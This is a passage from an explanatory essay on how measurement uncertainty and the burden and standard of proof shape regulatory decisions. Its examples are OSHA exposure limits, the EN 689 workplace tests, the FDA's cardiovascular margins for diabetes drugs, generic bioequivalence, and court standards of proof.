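Suppose the limit is 100 parts per million, the reading is 107 and the sampling and analytical error (SAE) is 0.10. The reading is 1.07 times the limit, so the bounds are 0.97 and 1.17. Because the lower bound is not above 1, the inspector cannot cite the employer. With this SAE, the doubtful zone covers readings above 90 and up to 110 parts per million.

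The zone can be much wider. In an OSHA example, a worker's sample contains 6.07 mg/m³ of carbaryl, an insecticide with a limit of 5.0. The reading is 21% over the limit, but the method's SAE is 0.23, so the lower bound is 0.98 times the limit and the sample does not establish a violation.

The SAE combines the laboratory's error with the error in collecting the air:

SAE = 1.645 × √(CV² + 0.05²)

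CV is the standard uncertainty of the laboratory analysis as a fraction of the result, and 0.05 is the uncertainty OSHA assumes for sampling, mainly in the pump's flow rate. The SAE would be about 0.08 even if the laboratory analysis had no uncertainty.

Two other conventions help the employer. The inspector counts any time without a sample as zero exposure, so a worker who breathes a concentration of 110 for eight hours but wears the pump for only seven gets a reading of about 96. If the pump's flow rate differs before and after the shift, the inspector may use the higher figure, which gives a lower concentration. But inspectors choose to sample the workers likely to have the highest exposures.

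After a "possible overexposure" result, OSHA tells the inspector to consider taking more samples, depending partly on how serious the hazard is. If the inspector takes none, or the new results are also in the doubtful zone, the inspector may tell the employer and the workers' representative that the worker could be overexposed but the data don't prove it. The inspector should also encourage the employer to reduce the exposure or test further. The result alone doesn't oblige the employer to do either, so the worker bears the risk in the meantime.

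### What a careful employer has to show

Leidel and colleagues divide the burden of proof between inspector and employer, much as ISO later did between the buyer and supplier of machine parts. The inspector has to prove a breach, and a careful employer should aim to prove compliance. With one full-shift sample, a limit of 100 and a standard uncertainty of 10, the inspector needs a reading above about 116 to prove a breach, and the employer needs one below about 84 to prove compliance. If the worker's true exposure is 90, the employer complies but has only a 26% chance of proving it.

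The federal rules proposed at the time did not require the employer's test, but Leidel and colleagues thought that "the well-intentioned employer" would want to use it for the extra protection it gives workers.

They also considered an employer's objection that a 5% risk of wrongful citation is too high when a worker's exposure is exactly at the limit. With two half-shift samples and the same uncertainty, reducing the risk to 1% would raise the inspector's decision limit from 111.6 to 116.4. If a worker's true exposure were 111.6, the chance of a citation would fall from 50% to 27%. They kept 5% for both employer and worker, which they considered reasonable protection.

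A reading of 80 may prove that one worker's exposure was legal on one shift, but the law covers every worker on every shift. BOHS points out that if a limit may never be exceeded, no monitoring programme can prove that an employer will always comply, because the next reading may be higher. Such a limit also gives employers a reason to stop measuring after a couple of good results. If 1% of shifts exceed the limit, three samples have a 3% chance of including at least one of them, and 25 samples have a 22% chance.

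According to BOHS, the American regulator accepts a sound sampling programme as compelling evidence of compliance with its formaldehyde limit if the programme shows "at least with a 95 percent certainty" that all employees are below the limit. BOHS knew of no similar statement in Europe, though it says that enforcers there usually look at ventilation, maintenance and working practices as well as exposure measurements.

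### Duties that begin at half the limit

Some American standards set a second, lower figure called the action level, often half the limit. Exceeding it triggers duties such as regular measurements, training and, for some substances, medical checks, but is not a violation. Under the draft rules that Leidel and colleagues explain, an employer had to measure a worker's exposure at least every two months if a reading reached the action level, and every month if it exceeded the limit. The employer could stop after two consecutive readings below the action level, taken at least a week apart.

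The lower figure allows for day-to-day variation in exposure. Leidel and colleagues wanted employers to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of a worker's days exceeded the limit. They described the variation by the geometric standard deviation (GSD). If exposures follow a lognormal distribution with a GSD of 2, about two thirds of shifts are between half and twice the typical level. The table gives their estimates of the risk when a single day's reading is exactly half the limit.

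| Day-to-day variation (GSD) | Chance that at least 5% of other days exceed the limit |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 47% |
| 2.0 | 72% |
| 3.0 | 83% |

A reading of half the limit would meet the 95% aim only if the GSD was below about 1.22, and they thought very few workplaces were so stable. Even half the limit may therefore be too high for a trigger. If the GSD is 2, a reading of a quarter of the limit still leaves a chance of about 36% that at least 5% of days exceed the limit, but that reading alone would not trigger further measurements.

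The action level matters most for readings in the doubtful zone. With a sampling and analytical error (SAE) of 0.10, a reading of 107 doesn't prove that exposure exceeded a limit of 100, but it is high enough to prove exposure above an action level of 50. If the substance has an action level, the employer must then start monitoring, even though the inspector cannot cite the employer for overexposure. OSHA applies the same three zones to the action level, so the inspector still has to prove that exposure exceeded it, but the lower threshold protects workers earlier.

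### The European test for a group of workers

The European standard EN 689 addresses how employers can draw conclusions about days without measurements. Its purpose is to demonstrate compliance, according to iTeh's catalogue entry for the current edition, *EN 689:2018+AC:2019* (2019). The hygienist divides the workforce into groups with similar tasks and exposures, then takes three to five shift-long measurements in each group. *Is the New EN689 a Better Standard to Test Compliance* (D'Errico, Houba and Kromhout, 2021) lists the cut-offs for this preliminary test. A group passes if three readings are all below 10% of the limit, four are all below 15%, or five are all below 20%. It fails if any reading exceeds the limit.

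Results in between are undecided, and the employer has to take more measurements, at least six in all, for a full statistical test. The group passes only if the data show with 70% confidence that fewer than 5% of exposures exceed the limit. Otherwise it fails, because this test has no undecided result. This is a proof-of-compliance rule, and unlike the American inspector's test, it allows for variation between shifts.

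BOHS uses the same criterion, with at least nine measurements, and explains the calculation:

U = (ln L − ln GM) / ln GSD

L is the limit, and GM is the geometric mean of the readings, roughly the typical exposure. U (not the expanded uncertainty here) is the number of standard deviations between the typical exposure and the limit, on a logarithmic scale. If the hygienist knew the distribution exactly, a U of 1.645 would mean that 5% of exposures exceeded the limit. Nine readings give only a rough estimate of the distribution, so the group needs a U of at least 2.035. With 15 readings, it needs at least 1.917.

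For example, suppose nine readings have a GSD of 2 and the limit is 100. If their geometric mean is 24, U is 2.06 and the group passes. If it is 25, U is 2.00 and the group fails, although the best estimate is that only 2.3% of exposures exceed the limit.

Critics could object that 70% confidence is low, especially compared with the 95% that Leidel and colleagues wanted. At that level, a group in which exactly 5% of exposures exceed the limit has a 30% chance of passing. BOHS defends 70% as a balance between failing good workplaces and passing bad ones when the number of samples is modest. The next table shows the trade-off for nine measurements, assuming lognormal exposures.

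| Share of exposures over the limit | Chance of passing at 70% confidence | Chance of passing at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 23% |
| 5% | 30% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | 1.5% |

At 95% confidence, an employer with only 1% of exposures over the limit would fail about three times in four, and the geometric mean in the example could be no higher than about 12 to pass. The lower confidence level therefore has a practical justification, but it puts workers at greater risk because one in eight groups with twice the tolerated share of exposures over the limit would pass. This risk is harder to accept for a carcinogen than for a mild irritant, and the employer could reduce it by taking more measurements.

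A group can also pass while one of its members is regularly overexposed. BOHS therefore adds an individual test when differences between workers account for at least a fifth of the total variation. The group then passes only if there is less than a 20% chance that any one worker has more than 5% of exposures over the limit. EN 689 has no such test. D'Errico and colleagues found that 67 of 158 groups with repeated measurements varied enough between workers to need an individual test.

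After a failure, BOHS calls for prompt action, such as better ventilation or different working methods. After a pass, it suggests retesting every two years if the geometric mean is below a tenth of the limit, and every three months if it is above half the limit.

### Decisions based on a few samples

In 2006 British official guidance told employers that their controls were probably good enough if results were below a third of the limit, but did not say how many results they needed. BOHS tested the advice with three readings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a limit of 1. All three are below a third of the limit, but there is more than a 30% chance that 5% of exposures exceed the limit. The rule becomes reliable only with about a dozen samples from the most exposed workers.

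D'Errico and colleagues compared the 1995 and 2018 editions of EN 689, using 1,383 dust measurements from 210 groups of workers in the European minerals industry and an assumed limit of 1 mg/m³. Under the 1995 edition, a group could pass on a single reading below 10% of the limit, and 110 groups did. Only 68 groups passed when three readings all had to be below that level.

With three measurements under the 2018 edition, 32% of groups passed, 6% failed and 61% were undecided. With five, 44% passed, 11% failed and 45% were undecided. Sixty groups (29%) failed the full test, which used at least six measurements per group. Thirteen groups had failed with three measurements, so at least 47 of the 60 had not failed at that stage.

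Most of those 47 were probably undecided, because the strict cut-offs seldom clear a group with too many exposures above the limit. Suppose 5% of a group's exposures exceed the limit and the GSD is 2.5, which BOHS says is close to the median for workers with the same job title and workplace. The chance that three readings are all below 10% of the limit is under 1%, but the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is only 14%. The preliminary test therefore rarely gives false reassurance but often misses breaches, so the duty to keep measuring is essential.

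The choice of decision rule changed the result for 24 of the 210 groups. As the researchers applied it, the 1995 edition's full test required only that the estimated share of exposures over the limit be below 5%, and 36 groups failed. When they also required 70% confidence, as in the 2018 edition, 60 groups failed on the same data. The additional 24 had estimated shares below 5%, but the measurements didn't establish this with 70% confidence. Their employers would have passed under the 1995 edition but would have to improve their controls under the 2018 edition. The study can't show how often either edition was wrong, because nobody knew the groups' true exposures.

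## Drug approval rules that require a risk to be ruled out

An employer whose workers' exposure fails the European test has to improve its controls but can usually keep operating, whereas a drug company that cannot show its drug is safe may not sell it. American law requires the company to supply the evidence and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to refuse approval if the tests do not show safety, so inconclusive data keep the drug off the market. In 2008 the FDA made this general duty numerical for diabetes drugs by specifying how large an increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths a company had to rule out.

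### The rosiglitazone data

People with type 2 diabetes have too much sugar in their blood and a much higher risk of heart disease. Until 2008, manufacturers only had to show that a new diabetes drug lowered blood sugar (American Medical News, 2009). Doctors expected lower blood sugar to lead to fewer complications in the long run.

Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, had been on the market for eight years when Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic pooled the results of 42 trials in 2007. According to Tanne (2007), in *Study indicates diabetes drug linked to cardiovascular death*, the trials assigned 15,560 patients to rosiglitazone and 12,283 to treatment without it. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high with the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), and the odds of cardiovascular death were 1.64 times as high (0.98 to 2.74).

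An authority that had to prove some harm could narrowly have done so for heart attacks, because the lower bound is above 1, but not for deaths. It could not have proved an increase of at least 30% for either. A company that had to rule out an increase of 80% would also have failed on both, because both upper bounds are above 1.8. As with machine parts, the result depended on who had the burden of proof.

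*Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2007) reported interim results from a trial designed to resolve the doubt about rosiglitazone. The results were insufficient to show whether the drug raised the risk of heart attack, though they did show more heart failure. The final hazard ratio for cardiovascular hospitalisation or death was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.16, according to PowerPak's *Cardiovascular Outcome Trials (CVOTs)*. Critics thought the trial was too small and doubted its data. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and lifted most of the restrictions in 2013.

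Like rosiglitazone, the experimental drug muraglitazar raised concern. Of the 2,374 patients who took it, 35 died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups (FDA, 2018). In another trial, 257 patients died under intensive blood sugar treatment and 203 under standard treatment, so lower blood sugar was evidently not enough to show that a treatment was safe.

### The limits of 1.8 and 1.3

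FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) told companies to compare cardiovascular events in patients taking the new drug with those in a control group. Independent experts who did not know which treatment a patient had received would decide what counted as an event. The company then had to calculate the risk ratio, which is 1.0 if the drug makes no difference, and its 95% confidence interval. What happened next depended on the upper bound:

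- At 1.8 or above, the company needed more data before it applied for approval, if necessary from a large additional safety trial.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug if its benefits outweighed its risks, but would generally require a further trial to bring the bound below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, the company generally needed no further cardiovascular trial.

The guidance expressly allowed approval in the middle range, although *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* describes an upper bound above 1.3 as preventing approval. The guidance was also not legally binding, and a company could propose another method, though few would want to risk an application on one.

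This is a proof-of-compliance rule, with the estimated ratio as the reading and a k of 1.96, so a drug whose true ratio is exactly 1.8 has a 2.5% chance of passing the first test. The calculation uses logarithms so that ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equally far from 1.

A drug can fail even if the data contain no sign of harm. The table assumes two groups of equal size with the same number of events in each, so the estimated ratio is exactly 1.0.

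| Events in both groups together | 95% interval | Result under the 2008 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.40–2.52 | More data needed before approval |
| 40 | 0.54–1.86 | More data needed before approval |
| 122 | 0.70–1.43 | Approval possible, with a further trial |
| 611 | 0.85–1.17 | Approval possible, no further trial |

The first two rows use real event counts. When the FDA reviewed three diabetes drugs under development in 2008, it found 40 events in the saxagliptin trials, 38 in the liraglutide trials and 18 in the alogliptin trials. None of the three could have met the limit of 1.8 with an estimate of 1.0. The FDA approved saxagliptin in 2009 because its few events were less common with the drug than in the control groups. It refused alogliptin that year for lack of cardiovascular data and approved it only in 2013, after interim results from a new trial.

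The FDA was not willing to accept an 80% increase in risk. With 122 events, the upper bound falls below 1.8 only if the estimate is below 1.26. The guidance also said that an estimate of 1.5 "would not be reassuring" even with an upper bound under 1.8. That result would take more than 460 events, and its lower bound of about 1.25 would prove that the drug was harmful.

### The number of events needed

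A trial's precision depends on how many patients have a heart attack or stroke, or die of one, more than on how many take part. If two equal groups have D events between them and the true ratio is near 1, the standard uncertainty of the logarithm of the estimated ratio is about 2/√D. To pass, the company needs

ln(estimate) + 1.96 × 2/√D < ln(margin).

An estimate may come out above 1 by chance even if the drug is harmless. To have a 90% chance of passing, the company must leave room for an estimate 1.28 standard uncertainties too high. The distance from 0, the logarithm of 1, to the logarithm of the margin must therefore be (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√D. Solving for D gives the formula that Schoenfeld published in 1983:

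D = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

The company needs about 122 events for a margin of 1.8 (logarithm 0.588) and 611, five times as many, for a margin of 1.3 (logarithm 0.262). If 3% of patients have an event each year, 122 events require about 4,100 patient-years and 611 require about 20,400, where a patient-year is one patient followed for one year. With younger, healthier patients and a yearly rate of 1%, both figures triple. The FDA therefore told companies to include older and sicker patients, who are also likely to take the drug once it is on sale.

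The formula assumes the drug is harmless. A trial with 611 events has a 54% chance of excluding 1.3 if the true ratio is 1.1, and a 17% chance if it is 1.2. A protective drug needs far fewer events. The same arithmetic applies outside diabetes, such as when researchers monitor whether a new treatment shortens survival. *6 choose 4* (2024) explains that these researchers cannot choose the margin, the error rates and the number of events independently, because some of these determine the others.

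### What the trials found

By October 2018, companies had completed such trials for eight drugs, and none had found an increase in the combined risk of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. The table shows four of these trials. Patients in all four could take other diabetes drugs, so each compared the new drug plus usual care with a placebo plus usual care.

| Trial | Drug | Patients | Typical follow-up (years) | Events | Ratio (95% interval) |
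|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 | Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 2.1 | 1,222 | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) |
| EXAMINE | Alogliptin | 5,380 | 1.5 | 621 | 0.96 (upper bound 1.16) |
| LEADER | Liraglutide | 9,340 | 3.8 | 1,302 | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) |
| SUSTAIN-6 | Semaglutide | 3,297 | 2.1 | 254 | 0.74 (0.58–0.95) |

EXAMINE reached its event total with a third as many patients as SAVOR because it enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack or been hospitalized for unstable angina. SUSTAIN-6 took place before approval, and its designers planned for at least 122 events, the number the formula gives for excluding 1.8.

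SAVOR easily met the limit of 1.3 but showed a harm that the limit did not cover. About 3.5% of patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo. The increase in EXAMINE was similar in size but could have been due to chance, and the FDA could not tell whether a longer trial would have confirmed it. In 2016 the FDA added heart failure warnings to the drugs tested in both trials. Neither trial counted heart failure in its main outcome, so even a perfect estimate of that outcome would not have revealed the problem.

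LEADER found a benefit from liraglutide. *Inference for Cumulative Incidences and Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) reports that 608 patients had an event on liraglutide and 694 on placebo, and the interval Gerstein reports is entirely below 1. In SUSTAIN-6, semaglutide reduced cardiovascular events but was linked to more complications of diabetic eye disease. The ratio for those complications was 1.76 (interval 1.11 to 2.78), according to *Semaglutide and Cardiovascular Outcomes*.

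Another drug, empagliflozin, reduced cardiovascular deaths, a result that *SGLT2 inhibitors in T2D and associated comorbidities* calls unexpected. The FDA later approved both empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing cardiovascular risk, so trials that companies had to run to rule out harm also gave doctors new reasons to prescribe the drugs.

### The 2020 draft and the rule of three

In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, even one with no warning signs. They voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Most wanted to replace the two-step process with something simpler, and all wanted the trials to cover more outcomes, such as heart failure and kidney disease.

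FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) went further than the narrow majority. The agency withdrew the 2008 guidance, explaining that none of the trials had found a higher risk of events caused by blocked arteries and that some had found a lower one. Instead of the two margins, the new draft recommends at least 4,000 patient-years on each drug in late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients taking it for at least a year and 500 for at least two. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have cardiovascular disease or moderate to severe kidney disease. The FDA may still ask for enough events to rule out a particular risk if earlier data raise concern.

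The FDA's website still marked the document as a draft in May 2026, and the FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) lists no revised draft for that year. But the old limits have not applied since 2020, and the FDA now decides case by case. When it approved Eli Lilly's obesity pill orforglipron in April 2026, it asked for a further trial of possible heart and liver risks, as BioSpace's *Lilly's Foundayo posts 'outstanding' diabetes data, possibly easing FDA safety concerns* reports. Lilly's trial in diabetes found a ratio of 0.84 against insulin, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.20, according to HealthDay's *EASD* (2026). That would have met both old limits. The width of the interval implies only about 120 events, but the estimate was low enough to keep the upper bound below 1.3.

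A minimum number of patients also limits how large a risk can go unnoticed. Suppose none of n patients has a side effect such as liver failure. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The data rule out, at 95% confidence, any risk for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the largest risk that remains, p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

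If none of 1,500 patients treated for a year has liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 500. If a million people then took the drug, 2,000 of them might have liver failure in the first year. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 patients without a case. The rule holds only if the researchers notice every case and the patients resemble those who will take the drug later.

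A similar calculation applies to the FDA's reason for withdrawing the guidance. Eight drugs without a failure are too few for the approximation 3/n, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate. If the eight were a random sample of new diabetes drugs, nearly a third of such drugs could still be dangerous. The FDA also had biological knowledge and early trial data, but the clean record is weaker evidence than it may seem, especially since companies facing an expensive safety trial may have abandoned their riskier drugs early.

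### Generic drugs

A maker of generic drugs must show that its product delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original does, and about as fast. Usually a few dozen volunteers take both products at different times, and the company compares the peak concentration and the total exposure over time. For each measure, the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must lie between 80% and 125%.

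The limits of 0.80 and 1.25 are equally far from 1 on a logarithmic scale, because 0.80 is 1/1.25. A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, so a product exactly at either limit has a 5% chance of passing.

The estimate has to be well inside the limits, so a generic measured as delivering a fifth less of the drug than the original would fail, although people sometimes think the rule allows this. Suppose 24 volunteers take both products, and concentrations in the same person typically vary by 20% from one occasion to the next. The interval then extends about 10% either side of the estimate, so the product passes only if the estimate is between about 88% and 113%.

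If concentrations vary by 50%, an estimate of exactly 100% has an interval from 79% to 126%, and the product fails. The company would need around 100 volunteers for a 90% chance of passing, even if the two products were identical. The FDA therefore allows wider limits for some highly variable drugs. It sets narrower limits for drugs for which a small change in dose can be dangerous.

### Delay and the applicant's access to the drug

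Patients have a reason to object to these trials, because a good drug can't help them while its maker is still collecting events. Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Endpoints, CV Requirements Get Special Handling At FDA-Patient Meeting* reports that diabetes advocates asked the FDA to relax the cardiovascular requirements before approval. In the LEADER trial, about 18 fewer patients in every 1,000 had an event on liraglutide over nearly four years. At that rate, each year without the drug would mean roughly 500 more people with an event among 100,000 similar patients.

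According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Diabetes Guidance Encourages Enrollment Of Sicker Patients*, the FDA answered that development need not take longer if the company planned its trials well. That was optimistic for small programmes, but the two-step rule limited the delay. A trial with 10,000 patients and a yearly event rate of 3% would collect 122 events in about five months once everyone had enrolled, and 611 in about two years. The FDA let companies sell the drug during the remaining year and a half, so patients who took it in that time bore the risk that the final result would be bad.

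The two steps had a drawback. The maker of canagliflozin applied for approval using interim results from its trial, CANVAS. Because the application revealed these results, the company dropped a plan to enlarge CANVAS and started a second trial instead.

The main argument for putting the burden on the company is that nobody else can easily produce the evidence. Before approval, the company controls the supply of the drug and the trial data. Even after rosiglitazone had been on sale for years, Nissen and Wolski had to combine trials designed for other purposes, and without the original patient records they could not analyse when events occurred. If inconclusive data counted in the company's favour, it would have little reason to run a large trial that might end its sales.

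This is a good reason to make the applicant pay for the research and to have any remaining doubt count against it. It does not show how much doubt must be removed before the first sale, or that every drug needs the same trial. The advisers who split 10 to 9 disagreed mainly about whether every drug needs the same trial. Requiring a trial only when there are early warning signs saves time for drugs that look safe, but it works only if the early trials are large enough to produce a warning, and trials with 18 events seldom are.

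### Who chooses the margin

The FDA chose the limits of 1.8 and 1.3 itself. Most of its advisers in 2008 had favoured an upper bound between 1.2 and 1.4, and the final limit of 1.3 is midway between them. The guidance gives no calculation for either figure, though a small change in the limit greatly changes the number of events a company needs. By the events formula, at 90% power, excluding 1.4 takes 372 events and excluding 1.2 takes 1,265. Many advisers in 2018 supported a single limit of 1.5 before approval, which would take 256 events. That would have been stricter than the old limit of 1.8 before approval, but more lenient than the old limit of 1.3 afterwards.

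Cost is a legitimate reason for choosing a wider margin, since patients gain no protection from a trial that no company can complete. The size of the possible harm also matters. A ratio of 1.3 means nine extra events a year per 1,000 patients if the usual rate is 3%, but only three if the rate is 1%. A drug with large benefits may justify more risk than one that adds to a dozen similar products.

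Where no rule fixes the margin, companies often propose it. Before the 2008 guidance, the designers of a safety trial of Cycloset, another diabetes drug, chose a margin of 1.5 for all serious adverse events and a one-sided error rate of 5%, twice the rate implied by the later rule (*A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial to assess safety and tolerability*). *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials* found that when companies asked the European Medicines Agency about margins in 2008 and 2009, the agency recommended a stricter one in 40% of its replies.

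Even a margin agreed in advance can become too lenient if it is set in percentage points. Suppose researchers expect 8% of the control group to have an event and allow two points more with the new drug, a ratio of 1.25. If only 4% of the control group have one, the same two points allow a ratio of 1.5. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* recalculated margins from the observed event rates, and the conclusion changed in one trial in four. A margin set as a ratio avoids this problem, but patients who stop taking their drug can still make a harmful treatment look safer than it is.

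The right margin also depends on what the drug is compared with. In a trial that led to a new approval in August 2026, Eli Lilly compared its diabetes drug tirzepatide with dulaglutide, which had itself reduced cardiovascular events by about 12% against placebo. A drug 30% worse than dulaglutide would be about 14% worse than placebo, so a margin of 1.3 could have let a harmful drug pass. Eli Lilly's *FDA approves Lilly's Mounjaro (tirzepatide) to reduce cardiovascular risk* (2026) reports an upper bound of 1.01, and even at that bound tirzepatide would keep most of dulaglutide's estimated benefit.

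## Burdens and standards of proof as reasons for the allocation

The FDA kept alogliptin off the market for years because its maker had too little data, and English prosecutors take no action against a driver with a breath reading of 38 µg. Both decisions follow from two choices that lawyers treat separately. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be to count as conclusive.

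With a limit of 100 and a standard uncertainty of 5, the burden of proof determines which side of 100 the decision limit is on, and the standard of proof determines how far from 100 it is. The table assumes that the decision-maker knows nothing about the case except the reading.

| Standard of proof | Decision limit if the authority must prove a breach | Decision limit if the regulated party must prove compliance |
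|---|---|---|
| More likely than not (50%) | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 103.4 | 96.6 |
| 95% | 108.2 | 91.8 |
| 99.9% | 115.5 | 84.5 |

Under a 50% standard of proof, the burden matters only for a reading of exactly 100, so the face-value rule amounts to the ordinary standard of American civil courts. Under a 95% standard, moving the burden from one side to the other moves the decision limit by more than 16 units. A legislature that wants to put the burden on the regulated party can soften the effect by lowering the standard. If a party with a true value of 95 has to prove compliance, it fails 74% of the time under a 95% standard but 37% of the time under a 75% standard. The European workplace test, which requires 70% confidence, is a compromise of this kind.

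### Three standards in American courts

The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) shows how much the standard of proof can matter even when the burden stays on the same party. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only that this be more likely than not, and the judge acknowledged that the evidence might not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. He sent the boy to a training school, where he could have been held for up to six years. The Supreme Court reversed because a child accused of a crime has the same right as an adult to proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

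Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, argued that the standard of proof should reflect how bad each kind of error is for society. In a civil suit over money, a mistake in favour of either side is about equally bad, so the judge need only decide which account is more probable. In a criminal case, Harlan thought it "far worse" to convict an innocent man than to let a guilty one go free. A lower standard in criminal trials would free fewer guilty people but convict many more innocent ones.

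Nine years later, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court chose a standard between these two. Texas had committed Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted he was ill but denied he was dangerous, and he wanted the state to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Because he stood to lose his liberty, the court required more than a bare probability, but it held that "clear and convincing" evidence was enough.

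Some of the court's reasons apply to measurements too. The state wasn't punishing Addington, and doctors and relatives could still correct a mistake later. Releasing somebody who needed treatment would also harm them. Finally, psychiatrists can seldom be certain that a patient will be dangerous, so the criminal standard might have kept the state from committing people who needed care. The last reason resembles the argument for 70% confidence in workplaces, where few employers could meet a 95% standard with nine samples.

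Courts have trouble expressing their standards of proof as numbers. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Wigmore's remark that nobody had invented a way to measure the intensity of human belief. A laboratory can state its confidence exactly, but that figure doesn't measure how strongly a judge should believe that somebody broke the limit.

### A rule based on the cost of each error

Harlan's reasoning leads to a simple formula. Let C1 be the cost of a wrongful finding, C2 the cost of a missed breach, and p the probability of a breach in light of everything the decision-maker knows. If the authority finds a breach, the expected cost is (1 − p)C1, because the finding is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't, the expected cost is pC2. Finding a breach is the cheaper choice when pC2 > (1 − p)C1, or

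p > C1/(C1 + C2).

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful finding is ten times as bad as a missed breach, the authority should act only when the probability of a breach exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed breach is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the authority should sometimes act even when the party has probably complied.

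With a limit of 100, u = 5 and no other information, these thresholds give decision limits of 106.7, 100 and 93.3. The same formula can therefore justify a proof-of-breach rule, a face-value rule or a proof-of-compliance rule, depending on how serious a false finding of breach is compared with a missed breach.

The threshold of proof depends only on how harmful one kind of error is relative to the other. Louis Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects on this ground to the common argument that criminal cases need strict proof because the stakes are high. If a crime is very serious, a wrongful acquittal is worse too, and multiplying both harms by ten leaves the threshold unchanged. Justifying strict proof therefore requires a reason why a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal.

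By the same formula, a standard of 95% treats a wrongful penalty as 19 times as bad as a missed offence, and a standard of 99.9% treats it as 999 times as bad. The second ratio is easier to justify for a speeding ticket than it seems, because an allowance for measurement error mostly excuses drivers who are barely over the limit, and missing one of them does little harm. C2 is therefore lower than it would be for a typical speeding offence. This justification fails where harm rises steeply just above a limit.

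### Why 95% confidence isn't a 95% probability of guilt

Applying the cost rule requires knowing the probability that this party broke the limit. A 95% confidence level alone doesn't give that probability, which also depends on the base rate (the share of tested parties that are in breach) and on how close the compliant parties are to the limit.

Suppose an authority tests 1,000 parties with a standard uncertainty (u) of 5 and acts on readings above 108.2. If every party in breach has a true value of 110, each has a 64% chance of being caught.

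| The 1,000 parties tested | Wrongful findings | Correct findings | Share of findings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 at 100, 20 at 110 | 49 | 13 | 21% |
| 500 at 100, 500 at 110 | 25 | 319 | 93% |
| 980 at 90, 20 at 110 | about 0.1 | 13 | 99% |

The confidence level is the same in all three rows. In the first row, breaches are rare and every compliant party is right at the limit, so nearly four in five findings are wrong. A reading of 109 in that row means a 9% chance of a breach, far below Blackstone's 91%. In the last row, breaches are just as rare, but the compliant parties are far enough below the limit that almost none of them fails.

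Kaplow gives a legal version. If a kind of evidence turns up in 10% of guilty cases and 5% of innocent ones, and a court hears equal numbers of both, two in three defendants with that evidence against them are guilty. If the court hears only 20 guilty cases for every 100 innocent ones, two in seven are guilty, although the evidence is the same.

Many people would find it unfair to convict a driver partly because most drivers stopped on that road at night are drunk. But the police can change the base rate by choosing whom to test, even if nobody mentions it in court. If they arrest only people who drive very erratically and then fail a roadside test, most of those who reach court will be guilty. Random testing of a population that mostly complies calls for a higher decision limit or a second test before anyone loses a licence.

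### Deterrence and lawful conduct

The cost rule treats the cases before the authority as fixed. Kaplow's main objection is that the standard of proof also affects what people do before anyone tests them. A lower standard deters harmful acts more strongly but also discourages more lawful conduct that might be mistaken for a breach. He would set the standard where the gain from slightly more deterrence equals the loss from discouraging slightly more lawful conduct.

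Suppose the fine for a breach is £1,000 and a firm has a one in ten chance of being tested in a given year. With the same limit and uncertainty, a firm with a true value of 105 faces an average penalty of £26 a year under the 95% proof-of-breach rule and £84 at face value. If it saves £50 a year by emitting 105 instead of cleaning up, only the face-value rule will deter it. A firm that lawfully emits 95 faces an average penalty of 40p a year under proof of breach and £16 at face value. If emitting 95 is worth £10 a year to that firm, the face-value rule will deter it from emitting at a level the law allows.

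The authority could instead keep the proof-of-breach rule and triple the fine. The average penalty would then be £78 at 105 and about £1.20 at 95. This would provide nearly as much deterrence as the face-value rule, with much less discouragement, but the few firms wrongly fined would each pay three times as much. Kaplow treats the standard of proof, the size of penalties and the amount of enforcement as choices a government should make together.

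He also shows that stricter proof can increase the number of wrongful findings. If the police investigate only after a crime, weaker deterrence means more crimes, more investigations and more innocent suspects. With routine tests, stricter proof could have the same effect because firms that no longer fear a wrongful fine may move from 90 up to 100, where wrongful findings are much more common.

*Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, an economic comparison of legal systems, similarly argues that the common-law standard doesn't minimise expected error but may give people the strongest incentives to behave well. Choosing a standard for its incentives is difficult in practice because, as Kaplow acknowledges, the relevant quantities are hard to find and vary a great deal between areas of law. An authority would need to know how many firms are close to changing their behaviour, whereas the cost rule needs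 only a ratio of two harms and a probability.

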